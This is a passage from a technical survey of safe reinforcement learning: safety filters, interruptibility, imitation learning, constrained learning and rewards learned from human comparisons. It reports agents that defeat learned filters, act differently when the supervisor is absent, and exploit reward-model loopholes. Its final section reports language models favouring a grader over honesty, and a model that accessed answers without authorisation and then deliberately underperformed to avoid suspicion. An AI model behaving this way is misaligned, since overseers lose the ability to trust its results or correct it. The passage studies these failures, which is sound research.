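where α sets the weight of the penalty. With α = 1, a filter that shortens a step from 0.5 to 0.2 metres costs the agent 0.3² = 0.09. The penalty comes before any harm occurs and grows with the size of the correction. It also makes the agent less dependent on the filter, as Yang and colleagues found. However, an agent can reduce the penalty by finding actions that the filter wrongly accepts. Langlois and Everitt cite the experiments of Saunders and colleagues, who penalised blocked actions, as a case where an agent learned to defeat a learned filter.

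An agent can also learn to check whether the supervisor is there if penalties depend on it. In another gridworld by Leike and colleagues, the supervisor is present half the time, and the agent can see when. A shortcut carries a penalty of 30, but only when the supervisor is present. A2C and Rainbow both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Q-learning offers no protection here because the supervisor changes the reward, not the action.

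Penalizing the falls themselves avoids this problem because the penalty applies whether or not anyone is watching, but the robot has to fall to learn about it.

An agent's dependence on an override may or may not be a problem, depending on how long the override lasts. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a safety filter need not reduce the performance an agent can eventually reach, as long as the same filter stays on afterwards. The same reasoning applies to permanent shields, but usually not to human supervisors, because they usually stop supervising at some point.

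### Where the theorems stop

The theorems describe an agent with unlimited experience. Under Orseau and Armstrong's schedule, with c = c′ = 1, two actions and an interruption on every visit, the agent tries an action it doesn't currently prefer only about seven times in the first million visits to a state. With so few tries, a few early interruptions can leave a lasting bias. The theorems also assume that the agent can reach every state from every other, which rules out permanent damage.

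Even with unlimited experience, ignoring interruptions is sometimes the wrong aim. If someone shuts the robot down every night at 2 a.m., it should be off the ledge by then, but a robot that expects no interruptions won't plan for the shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

Q-learning can lose safe interruptibility when several agents learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because Adam's car then never slows down. When snow makes braking necessary, Adam is afraid to brake.

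This happens because each car treats the other as part of its environment. Suppose two agents earn 1 whenever they pick the same action. One would always pick action 0, but interruptions force it to pick action 1 on 60% of steps. The other then learns to value action 0 at 0.4 and action 1 at 0.6, although action 0 would be right without interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Q-learners keep the property if each one learns values for the combined actions of all agents. If they learn only about their own actions, the remedy is to signal every interruption to all agents and have them discard the interrupted steps.

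Discarding steps is safe only if the decision to interrupt does not depend on how the step turned out. If the engineer deleted every crossing on which the supervisor reacted to a slide, robots would appear never to slide on the ledge in the remaining data.

El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks for later work. When Q-values are stored in a table, visiting some states more often because of interruptions doesn't matter in the long run. They warn that a network may overfit to those states, and suggest sampling more often from replay buffer steps that came long after an interruption.

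Partial observation causes a different problem, which can appear even after training has ended. An agent that can't see everything needs a memory of recent observations, and during an override this memory fills with the results of manoeuvres the agent didn't choose. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated drones that had to avoid ten other aircraft, running each flight with and without an override. Their agent used PPO, which is not value-based, but they expect the problem to affect any policy that relies on its history.

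In 15% of the flight pairs, the drone collided after regaining control in the flight with the override but not in the other. This figure excludes collisions during the override or within 15 steps of its end. To separate the effect of memory from that of position, memory from overridden flights was copied into drones that had flown without an override, which alone raised the collision rate by 4.6%. One long override did more harm than several short ones. The overridden flight failed and its counterpart succeeded in 48% of pairs with a single 20-step override, compared with about 30% with four five-step overrides. Erasing the memory after an override made collisions more frequent, because it also removed useful information.

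Giving the agent two more inputs helped: its last proposed action and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. Three network designs that used these inputs reduced the collision figure from 15% to between 4% and 6%. In a test where a human operator took over once per flight, the share of flights that failed because of the override fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%.

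## How these methods compare with imitation learning

The methods covered so far add human knowledge to a Q-function. In imitation learning, the agent copies the expert's actions and, in the simplest versions, never estimates their value. The advantage for the delivery robot is that if the engineer always takes the long route, the robot does too, and it cannot learn from successful crossings that the ledge is worth 9. But the robot may act dangerously in states the engineer never visited.

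### How small errors compound

Behaviour cloning trains a network on recorded pairs of states and expert actions to predict the expert's action from the state. This requires no reward and no trial and error, so the training itself harms no one.

A network predicts best on cases that resemble its training examples. A cloned agent's actions determine which states it reaches next, so one mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar. Suppose the cloned robot wrongly takes the short route at A on 1% of runs. It has no examples for B, so its choice there is arbitrary, and it might step sideways half the time. It would then fall on five runs per thousand, although the engineer never fell.

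Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound, so that the guarantee worsens with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a run, π is the clone, π* is the expert and T is the number of steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is how often the clone disagrees with the expert in states the expert visits. The chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε, and a mistake can add at most T to the total cost, so the clone's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.01 = 100, but no 100-step run can cost more than that, so the bound guarantees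 nothing in this case.

Real tasks may produce far fewer mistakes than the bound allows, but some come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The program is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. In use, it is given its own last prediction, so a mistake carries over until another mistake reverses it. Their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions instead of one.

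### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects expert actions for the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let this policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything and repeat from step 2.

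The bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in states the learner visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With u = 1, a 1% error rate over 100 steps allows an extra cost of 1 instead of 100. (The full theorem adds a constant and requires enough rounds of training.) But a 1% error rate is usually harder to achieve in the states the learner visits, which include unusual ones it reaches by mistake, than in the states on the expert's path.

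The size of u depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistake. If a car drifts slightly and a good driver could straighten it within a few steps, u is small. If the mistake is permanent and every later step costs 1, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible accidents, which matter most for safety.

In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, Ross and colleagues found that a cloned driver fell just as often after training on extra laps of human driving, which were all similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training, and never after 15. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert (a planning program) always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger collected the missing examples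 by letting the learner get stuck and recording what the expert would do there.

Collecting examples that way is dangerous on a real machine. The delivery robot would step off the ledge before the engineer marked "forward" as the correct action.

### When long tasks do not hurt cloning

The quadratic bound counts mistakes step by step, but counting whole runs gives a more favourable bound. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and let p be the share of the expert's runs on which the clone would choose a different action at least once. On the remaining runs, the clone does exactly what the expert does. If the clone can do worse than the expert by at most R over a run, its expected loss is at most R × p, however many steps the run has.

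The value of p depends on the number of recordings. If one of N candidate policies copies the expert perfectly, and training finds a policy that matches all n recorded runs, then with probability 1 − δ

p ≤ ln(N/δ) / n

With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and 95% confidence, p is at most 1.7%. This limit is the same for runs of 100 steps and runs of 10,000, because longer runs offer more chances to go wrong but also provide more examples per recording. If the only harm is a crash that ends the run, R is 1, and the clone's crash rate is at most 1.7 percentage points higher than the expert's.

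A perfect copy of a human driver is hard to learn, because people don't steer identically each time they pass the same spot and they react to things the camera misses. The network may also be too simple. The kart-driving model computed its steering as a weighted sum of pixel colours in a tiny image, so it probably couldn't match a person however many laps it trained on. Part of the compounding error in such experiments may therefore come from a weak model or too little data, which a better network and more recordings could fix without live supervision.

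### Letting the person decide when to take over

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that DAgger suits human experts badly. In some versions, the person turns the wheel while the program drives, so their steering has no effect. In others, control switches at random between the two, which can feel like a delay in the controls and lead people to overcorrect. In both cases, a half-trained policy is driving at least some of the time.

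In human-gated DAgger, a person takes over when the situation looks unsafe and keeps control until it is safe again. The training data include only the initial demonstrations and the person's actions during takeovers. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They cloned a policy from 10,000 steps of human driving, then refined it in five rounds of up to 2,000 steps each. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the human-gated policy had neither. The tests covered only five obstacle layouts, and the researchers warn that this limits their statistical significance.

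They also used the takeovers to estimate when the finished policy is unreliable. The policy consisted of several networks, and the researchers defined doubt as how much the networks' outputs differed. They set a threshold at the average doubt during the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, cars that started in situations with doubt above the threshold collided about 12 times as often per metre as cars that started below it. A threshold like this could trigger a switch to a more cautious controller, but they left that for later work.

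The method needs a person who can spot danger and react quickly. It also treats every correction as an example to copy, which is risky when live corrections are worse than demonstrations, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found.

### Q-learning as an imitator

A change of reward turns Q-learning into an imitation method. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every step the agent takes a reward of 0. Each training batch contains equal numbers of demonstrated steps and agent steps. The agent learns with soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum in the update target with the smooth version that conservative Q-learning also uses.

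If we use the ordinary maximum for simplicity, an engineer's demonstration of the long route gives its three steps values of 1, 1.9 and 2.71, counting back from the goal. The ledge has no demonstrated steps and is worth 0, so the robot takes the long route. Its own trips then enter the buffer with a reward of 0, which lowers the average reward for the long route's steps. But half of every batch is demonstrations, so that average stays at 0.5 or more, and Q(A, long) stays at about 1.36 or more.

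Unlike cloning, SQIL also gives the agent a reason to return to states the expert demonstrated. If moving forward from B led to D on the long route, it would be worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and stepping sideways would be worth 0. But in the original layout, moving forward leads straight to the goal and earns nothing, so both actions are worth 0, and a robot that strays onto the ledge has no reason to prefer making the delivery to falling.

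This reward is almost the same as the reward for human control that failed in the takeover experiments. It works here because the expert recorded the demonstrations in advance, so the agent can't increase its reward by getting into trouble and waiting for a human to take over.

Reddy and colleagues tested SQIL on a racing game. When the car started as it did in the demonstrations, SQIL scored 704 and cloning 698. When it started at a right angle to the track, which no demonstration covered, SQIL scored 375, cloning −45 and the expert 480. In a moon-landing game with an unfamiliar starting position, SQIL succeeded 89% of the time and cloning 7%. SQIL's success rate fell to 12% when the agent's own steps were left out of its training data. Its advantage therefore comes from practising, and SQIL has no safeguard against crashes during that practice.

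The mathematics shows how close the two families are. If an agent picks actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), the cloning loss for an expert action a_E is

log Σ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_E)

Conservative Q-learning uses the same expression as its penalty. Reddy and colleagues showed that SQIL is nearly the same as minimising this loss plus a term that makes the values consistent from one step to the next. DQfD's margin loss is also a form of imitation. In practice, the methods differ in whether a task reward can outweigh the imitation, as it can in DQfD and conservative Q-learning. SafeQIL, which keeps the task reward, had lower safety costs than adversarial imitation on all four tasks that Papadopoulos and Vouros tested.

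### A direct comparison in MetaDrive

Peng and colleagues compared both families in the MetaDrive driving simulator, with a person supervising by keyboard. The table adds three methods to those already described. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a discriminator to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the agent for steps that look like the expert's. SAC and TD3 learn from a hand-written reward that includes a penalty for crashes, and the constrained version of SAC is also trained to keep crashes under a limit.

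| Method | Human steps | Total steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 30,000 | – | 39 | 0.39 | 97% |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | – | – | 2.17 | 7% |
| GAIL | 30,000 | 2 million | 25,900 | 1.31 | 0% |
| Human-gated DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 4.5% |
| Intervention weighted regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 1.46 | 46.5% |
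| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 1.65 | 14% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |
| SAC | 0 | 1 million | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |
| TD3 | 0 | 1 million | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 0 | 1 million | 1,840 | 0.72 | 73% |

PVP succeeded about as often as SAC with roughly one thirty-sixth of the training crashes, a reduction that would matter greatly on real roads. But SAC also trained for 25 times as many steps. PVP had 1.9 crashes per thousand training steps, compared with 2.8 for SAC and 1.7 for TD3. The human driving alone had 1.3 per thousand steps. PVP therefore had fewer crashes than SAC mostly because it learned in fewer steps. However, comparing these rates may understate how much the supervisor helped, because an unsupervised agent probably crashes more often early in training than its average over a million steps.

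Human supervision protected the car during PVP's training, but not after the supervisor left. The finished PVP agents crashed 0.90 times per test run, almost twice as often as TD3's agents, which came close to the human driver's 0.39. The difference from SAC means little, since SAC's results varied widely between runs. A car can crash and still reach its destination, so a high success rate doesn't imply safe driving. When people supervised PVP with a steering wheel or a gamepad instead of a keyboard, the car crashed only 12 and 21 times in training, respectively, but the finished agents crashed 1.54 and 1.31 times per test run.

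One likely reason is that SAC and TD3 received a reward that directly penalized crashes, while PVP learned only from the takeovers. In a version of PVP that also received the reward, training crashes fell to 30 and test crashes to 0.77 per run, but the success rate also fell, to 75.5%.

Several details weaken the comparison. Peng and colleagues trained each standard reinforcement learning agent five times but repeated the experiments with human supervisors less often. They give no spread for human-gated DAgger, intervention weighted regression or HACO, so each of those results probably comes from a single run. As in CARLA, they report the best saved version of every agent, which makes all the methods look better than they would in practice, because finding the best version for a real car would take test drives that also involve crashes. The simulator also counts a crash for every time step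 in contact, so one long scrape counts as several crashes.

Human-gated DAgger did worse than plain cloning, which is particularly hard to interpret because DAgger's theory suggests the opposite, and the opposite happened in CARLA. The table supports the claim that PVP can learn from relatively little human data more strongly than the claim that imitation with takeovers fails.

### When each approach is preferable

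If the agent may not act at all while it learns, as in a hospital, the choice is between cloning and offline Q-learning, because SQIL, GAIL and every form of DAgger need the learner to act. Cloning is the better default when the records show a good expert's decisions, since it avoids Q-learning's maximum, which can pick out high value estimates that the records don't support. When the records are of mixed quality and the reward is trustworthy, offline Q-learning can favour the better decisions, while cloning copies whichever decisions were common.

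A clone that always picks the most likely action avoids its expert's rare mistakes. If the engineer takes the ledge by accident on 5% of runs, the clone takes the long route every time. But if most drivers use the ledge, the clone does too, however often they fall. To outperform its expert systematically, an agent needs another measure of success, such as the game scores that DQfD learned from. Both bounds above compare the learner's cost with the expert's, so neither guarantees any improvement on the expert.

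A reward that omits falls can lead the robot to abandon the longer, safer route the engineer demonstrated. If those demonstrations are the only information about falls, imitation learning preserves the engineer's caution better than a method in which the reward can outweigh it. An engineer who needs the robot to outperform people therefore has to include the harms in the reward or prevent them separately with a mask or shield.

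When nobody can write a reward function but someone can supervise training, the main options are human-gated imitation and a method such as PVP. PVP did better in both simulators and needed less human data in MetaDrive, but its own designers ran those tests. RLIF is a better fit when the supervisor can recognise trouble but can't correct it well. If the machine moves too fast for a person to react, none of these methods makes training safe, and behavioural cloning from recordings is a safer starting point.

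## How these methods compare with learning from rewards

Imitation learning uses no reward. The opposite approach puts people's knowledge of the task into the reward instead of learning from an expert's actions. Designers can write the reward by hand, perhaps with a limit on harm, or train a network to predict it from human judgments. Either method can fix the fault that keeps sending the delivery robot back to the ledge, because the robot's objective can now account for falls. In their usual forms, though, neither method stops the robot from falling while it learns.

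### A limit on harm instead of a penalty

An engineer who penalizes falls has to guess how large the penalty should be. In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer instead sets a limit on harm, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the agent stays within that limit.

A value-based agent needs two critics for this. Q_r estimates future reward as usual, and Q_c estimates future safety cost, such as the expected number of falls. *SGPC* (2026) gives the problem that the agent then solves:

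min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: E[Q_r(s,a)] − λ(E[Q_c(s,a)] − d)

Here π is the policy, d is the cost limit, and λ, a Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on the safety cost. Training alternates between moving the actor toward actions with a high Q_r − λQ_c and adjusting λ, which rises if the cost is above d and falls if it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. SAC and TD3 with this addition are called SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag.

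Suppose the robot slides off the ledge on 8% of crossings, and the engineer allows one fall per hundred runs. The short route across the ledge is worth 8.28 and averages 0.08 falls per run, while the long route is worth 8.1 and has no falls. The robot chooses the long route once the penalty, 0.08λ, exceeds the 0.18 difference in value, which happens when λ is above 2.25. If λ starts at zero and changes after each run by the expected number of falls minus the limit, it rises by 0.07 per run on the ledge. It passes 2.25 after 33 runs, by which time the robot has probably fallen two or three times. On the long route λ drops by 0.01 per run, so after about seven runs the robot goes back to the ledge for one run. It ends up crossing the ledge on one run in eight and falling on 1% of runs, which is the engineer's limit.

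The engineer never had to choose a penalty. If a delivery were worth 100 instead of 10, λ would settle near 22.5 and the robot would fall just as often. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), which subtracts the weighted cost from the reward, lists this independence from the reward as an advantage over ordinary reward shaping.

Real agents also swing between too much and too little caution, less predictably than in this example. The usual update for λ responds only to the accumulated error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a remedy from control engineering that also responds to the current error and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) shows that both updates are special cases of a more general controller, which reduced the swings further in simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning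 through Diffusion Models?* (2026) smooths the objective itself. Its agent reached the safety limit much sooner than with the standard formula, but the full method took almost three times as long to train as SAC with an ordinary multiplier.

All these methods need a program that can measure the cost. That is possible for falls, which a sensor can count, but no simple program can count the times a car made a cyclist nervous. The cost critic also has to learn from harm that has already happened, so a real robot would have to fall before the critic could estimate the 8% in the example. In the MetaDrive tests by Peng and colleagues, adding a constraint to SAC cut training crashes by only a third.

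*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe learning methods, found that constrained algorithms rarely reached zero violations even with the limit set to zero. Methods that correct individual actions before the agent carries them out reduced the cost further. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) applied constrained learning to a real legged robot, using SAC, a second critic for safety and an adjustable λ.

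### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise bad behaviour that they couldn't define in a program. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without giving them a hand-written reward. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network r̂, the reward model, learns to predict a reward for every step. It assumes that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

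P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(Σ₁ r̂) / [exp(Σ₁ r̂) + exp(Σ₂ r̂)]

where Σ₁ r̂ and Σ₂ r̂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Suppose the model gives a total of 2 to a clip of the delivery robot on the ledge and 1 to a clip of it on the long route. It then predicts that the engineer will prefer the ledge with a probability of 73%. If the engineer picks the long route, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.3. Training raises the predicted rewards on the long route and lowers those on the ledge. Once the totals have swapped, the loss is 0.3.

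The agent meanwhile trains on the predicted rewards. If the model predicts a low enough reward for the ledge, more experience doesn't lead the robot back to it. That does happen when human feedback only guides exploration or fades over time.

The formula doesn't fix the zero point of the reward. Adding the same number to every step's reward doesn't change the probability, because both clips are equally long. But it can change the best behaviour when the agent controls how long a run lasts. With an extra 2 per step, pacing forever would be worth 20 to the delivery robot, while the best delivery would be worth only 13.5. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also stopped runs from ending early, because a run that ends when a robot falls gives the agent a hint about the task.

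Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. A simulated hopping robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour, without anyone writing a reward for the task.

Christiano and colleagues trained these agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, rather than value-based methods. They chose them because the reward changes as the reward model learns, and policy-gradient methods had already worked with changing rewards. In Q-learning, every change to the reward model makes the rewards stored in the replay buffer out of date.

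### Adding demonstrations and a deep Q-network

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) solved this problem in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agent stores each step without a reward, and the program computes the reward each time training draws that step from the buffer. If the engineer's comparisons lower the model's rating of the ledge, every old crossing in the buffer gets a lower reward from then on.

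The agent was DQfD, the deep Q-network with a margin loss that favours an expert's actions. Training had five stages:

1. The agent imitates recordings of an expert playing between three and nine rounds of the game.
2. It then plays by itself, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips, each 1.7 seconds long.
3. In some versions, the program adds 1,000 comparisons of its own. Each pairs one of these clips with a clip of the expert and marks the expert's as better.
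4. The reward model trains on the comparisons, and the agent trains on the recordings again, now with predicted rewards.
5. The agent plays for 50 million steps. The annotator keeps comparing new clips, up to a total of 6,800 pairs, and the reward model keeps training.

At 750 comparisons an hour, the annotator's share comes to about nine hours. In most experiments a program did this job, preferring whichever clip had scored more points. The agent itself never saw the score. The table compares its average scores with those of the expert and of a DQfD agent trained on the true score:

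| Game | Expert | DQfD with learned reward | DQfD with true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

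The agent with the learned reward outscored its expert on three games, although the comparisons covered less than 1% of its experience. It beat pure imitation on every game except Private Eye according to the paper's main text, but on seven of nine games according to the abstract. On Private Eye, the comparisons seriously hurt performance unless the program added comparisons of its own. Demonstrations were essential on that game and on Montezuma's Revenge, where comparisons alone produced no progress. They typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, but they hurt performance on Enduro because the expert played badly.

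The Seaquest result is a warning about teaching safety through comparisons. The agent never learned to surface, which the player's submarine must do regularly. The penalty for losing a game was small, and staying down gave the agent more time to shoot enemies. Ibarz and colleagues explain that a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much, so 10 points against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. An engineer who considers a fall a hundred times worse than a delay can't express that in one comparison. The model can learn it only if the engineer also happens to compare both with something in between.

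Real annotators did better than the program on Beamrider, about as well on most games, and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which mattered mainly on Montezuma's Revenge. In that game they also marked down deaths, which the score ignores, and the agent became passive and did badly by the game's score. A safety engineer would probably mark down deaths too, and might also end up with a passive robot.

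### Exploiting the reward model

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to the clips that people have judged, but the agent seeks whatever behaviour the model scores highest. To test what happens when people stop judging clips, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better on any game, even though a finished model should have made learning easier. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, with their predicted reward rising while their real score collapsed.

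Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong. When people compared clips only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting loopholes in the reward model only when people had stopped comparing clips. If the comparisons continue, people see the agent exploiting a loophole and rank those clips lower, which corrects the model. This remedy comes late for safety, because the agent has to exploit the loophole before anyone can see it. It also requires annotators who want the right thing. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

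Hand-written rewards and learned blockers have loopholes too. Saunders and colleagues trained a Road Runner agent that learned to die at a precise moment so that it could replay part of the first level, which earned more than moving on to the second. Their early classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but failed once the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen and die there.

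### Asking about imagined behaviour

It would be safer to find such errors before the agent acts on them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which invents behaviour and asks a person to judge it. The program first learns a model of how the world responds to actions. It then searches for imagined runs τ that maximise

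J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how informative the run would be, p(τ) is how likely the world model considers it, and λ (a fixed setting here) controls how realistic it must be. ReQueST uses four versions of J. They look for runs on which several reward models disagree, runs with the highest predicted reward, runs with the lowest, and runs unlike any the person has judged. The runs with the highest predicted reward expose loopholes, and those with the lowest show what the reward model considers dangerous. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.

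For the delivery robot, the program could show the engineer an imagined sideways step at B and learn from the engineer's answer that the step is unsafe, without the robot having to fall. The finished agent in the paper plans with the world model, although Reddy and colleagues note that any reinforcement learning algorithm could use the learned reward.

In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Methods that used feedback only on real behaviour didn't learn to recognise any, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The test strongly favoured ReQueST, since the agents trained in the corner opposite the trap and were then tested starting next to it. A program gave the feedback in place of a person. The world model was also learned from random exploration, which can itself be dangerous.

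Rahtz, Varma and colleagues dealt with the last two problems in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena with open edges, with instructions not to fall. One more contractor spent about 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve for each to rate every moment. The agent had to eat three apples. It ate two on average, and the only falls during training were the contractors' own mistakes. R2D2, a Q-learning agent with a memory, learned to eat all three, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. R2D2 lost one point per fall, and it failed to learn the task when Rahtz and colleagues tried penalties of 5 and 10 points.

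In a second arena, the distance between two blocks determined R2D2's reward. R2D2 pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high, and barely attempted the task. ReQueST's agent mostly left the blocks alone, because people had marked touching them as bad and its reward didn't depend on where they were.

The method requires people who can explore safely and anticipate the dangers. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where opening the gripper is enough to turn a safe state into a disaster. Few people could safely record enough helicopter flying to train a world model.

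### What an hour of human time buys

A comparison judges behaviour that has already happened, while a block prevents it. The costs also depend on different things. The figures below follow from the experiments of Ibarz, Saunders, Rahtz and their colleagues:

| What the person does | Time needed | Does the harm happen first? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | 5 seconds | Yes, if a clip shows it |
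| Catches one catastrophe in Pong, with an untrained agent | 2.2 minutes | No |
| Catches one catastrophe in Pong, with an agent that has learned to avoid them | 22 hours | No |
| Judges one imagined clip | About 1 minute, after 160 hours of exploring | Only if an explorer slips |

Comparisons seem to take very little human time, but the agent learns about a danger from them only if it appears in the clips the annotator sees. Suppose an agent falls in one clip out of 10,000. Its 50 million steps contain two million clips, so it falls about 200 times. The 6,800 comparisons include 13,600 clips, so the annotator sees one or two of those falls. Someone who blocks actions would have to watch all two million clips, but could prevent every fall.

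Comparisons are a poor substitute for a block when the harm is rare and serious, or for a rule if someone can write one. They suit qualities that are visible in almost every clip, such as how smoothly a car drives. A designer can use both, with a reward model for driving style and a mask for the ledge.

### Graded rewards in language models

Learned and automatic rewards are now used most in training language models, where an automatic grader often scores the model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of the intended goal. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

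They therefore changed what the model believes about the grader by training two copies of it on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, and the other's said that it rewards honesty. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. If a model ignores the grader, both copies should behave alike.

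The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In an early version, the two copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time. In a late version, they broke it 87% and 9% of the time, so the model's honesty had come to depend heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour toward the grader's supposed preferences by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

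The Atari agents stumbled on behaviour that the reward model overrated, and further comparisons corrected the reward model. More feedback may not correct a language model that behaves well only where it predicts that its grader will reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that training then has nothing to penalise, and that extra feedback may only teach the model what graders check. They also cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

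Developers mostly train language models with policy-gradient methods, so results for Q-learning may not apply to language models. A block or an external filter works with any learner, but proxy value propagation and conservative Q-learning act on Q-values, which policy-gradient methods don't learn in the same form. The proof that Q-learning is unaffected by interruptions also doesn't cover policy-gradient methods.

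The choice of learning algorithm also affects scores when the human feedback is similar. With 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations, the deep Q-network of Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,600 on Enduro and 3,000 on Beamrider. With 5,500 comparisons, the policy-gradient agent of Christiano and colleagues scored 0 on Enduro and 10,000 on Beamrider.
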